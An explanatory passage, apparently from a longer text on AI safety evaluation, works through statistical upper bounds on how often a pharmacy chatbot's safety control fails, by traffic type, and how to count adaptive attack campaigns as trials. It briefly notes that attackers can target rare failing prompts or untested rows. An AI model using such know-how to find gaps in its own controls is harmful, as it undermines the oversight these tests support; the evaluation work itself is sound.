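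| Message length | Turns | Language | Topic | Traffic share | Prompts tested | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1–5 | English | Orders and opening hours | 60% | 30,000 | 0 | 0.010% |
| Short | 1–5 | English | Medicines | 25% | 20,000 | 4 | 0.046% |
| Short | 1–5 | Spanish | Medicines | 6% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% |
| Long | 1–5 | English | Medicines | 5% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
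| Short | Over 20 | English | Distress | 1% | 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Short | Over 20 | Spanish | Distress | 0.5% | 0 | – | 100% |
| Kinds not yet seen | | | | 2.5% | 0 | – | 100% |

The last row's traffic share is a Good-Turing estimate. The 3 in 3/n rises to about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 9.2 for four.

The observed failure rates for the tested kinds, weighted by traffic, add up to about 0.02%. Multiplying each upper bound by its traffic share gives a total of 0.08% for those kinds and 3% for the untested ones. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the untested 3% of traffic. Testing another 100,000 prompts about opening hours could lower the overall bound by at most 0.006 percentage points. Testing 300 Spanish conversations about distress and finding no failures would lower it by almost 0.5 points.

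Drug regulators face a similar problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the rule of three separately to patients grouped by age or sex. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the bounds for the pharmacy's five tested rows is too low could be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five at once, the pharmacy could use a 99% bound for each. This would replace 3/n with 4.6/n for a row with no failures and also raise the bounds for the other rows.

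The pharmacy only has to update the shares when the mix of traffic changes, but it has to test every row again if it changes the model or the system prompt.

None of these bounds applies to an attacker, who can search for the rare prompts that make the control fail and send only those, or choose prompts from the rows with no tests.

In tests against adaptive attackers, Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial, because an expert who sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one in response to the last answer is not producing independent prompts. Twenty such campaigns without a success therefore give an upper bound of about 14% on the success rate per campaign. Counting all 2,000 prompts as separate trials would wrongly give 0.15%. The 14% bound applies only to attackers with similar skill and resources.

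How much a failed attack campaign proves also depends on how often such campaigns succeed against weak controls and against strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, a failure divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of strong systems, even five failures divide those odds by less than eight. To measure the success rate against weak systems, a developer has to run the same campaign against a model known to be vulnerable. Kaur reports that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them.
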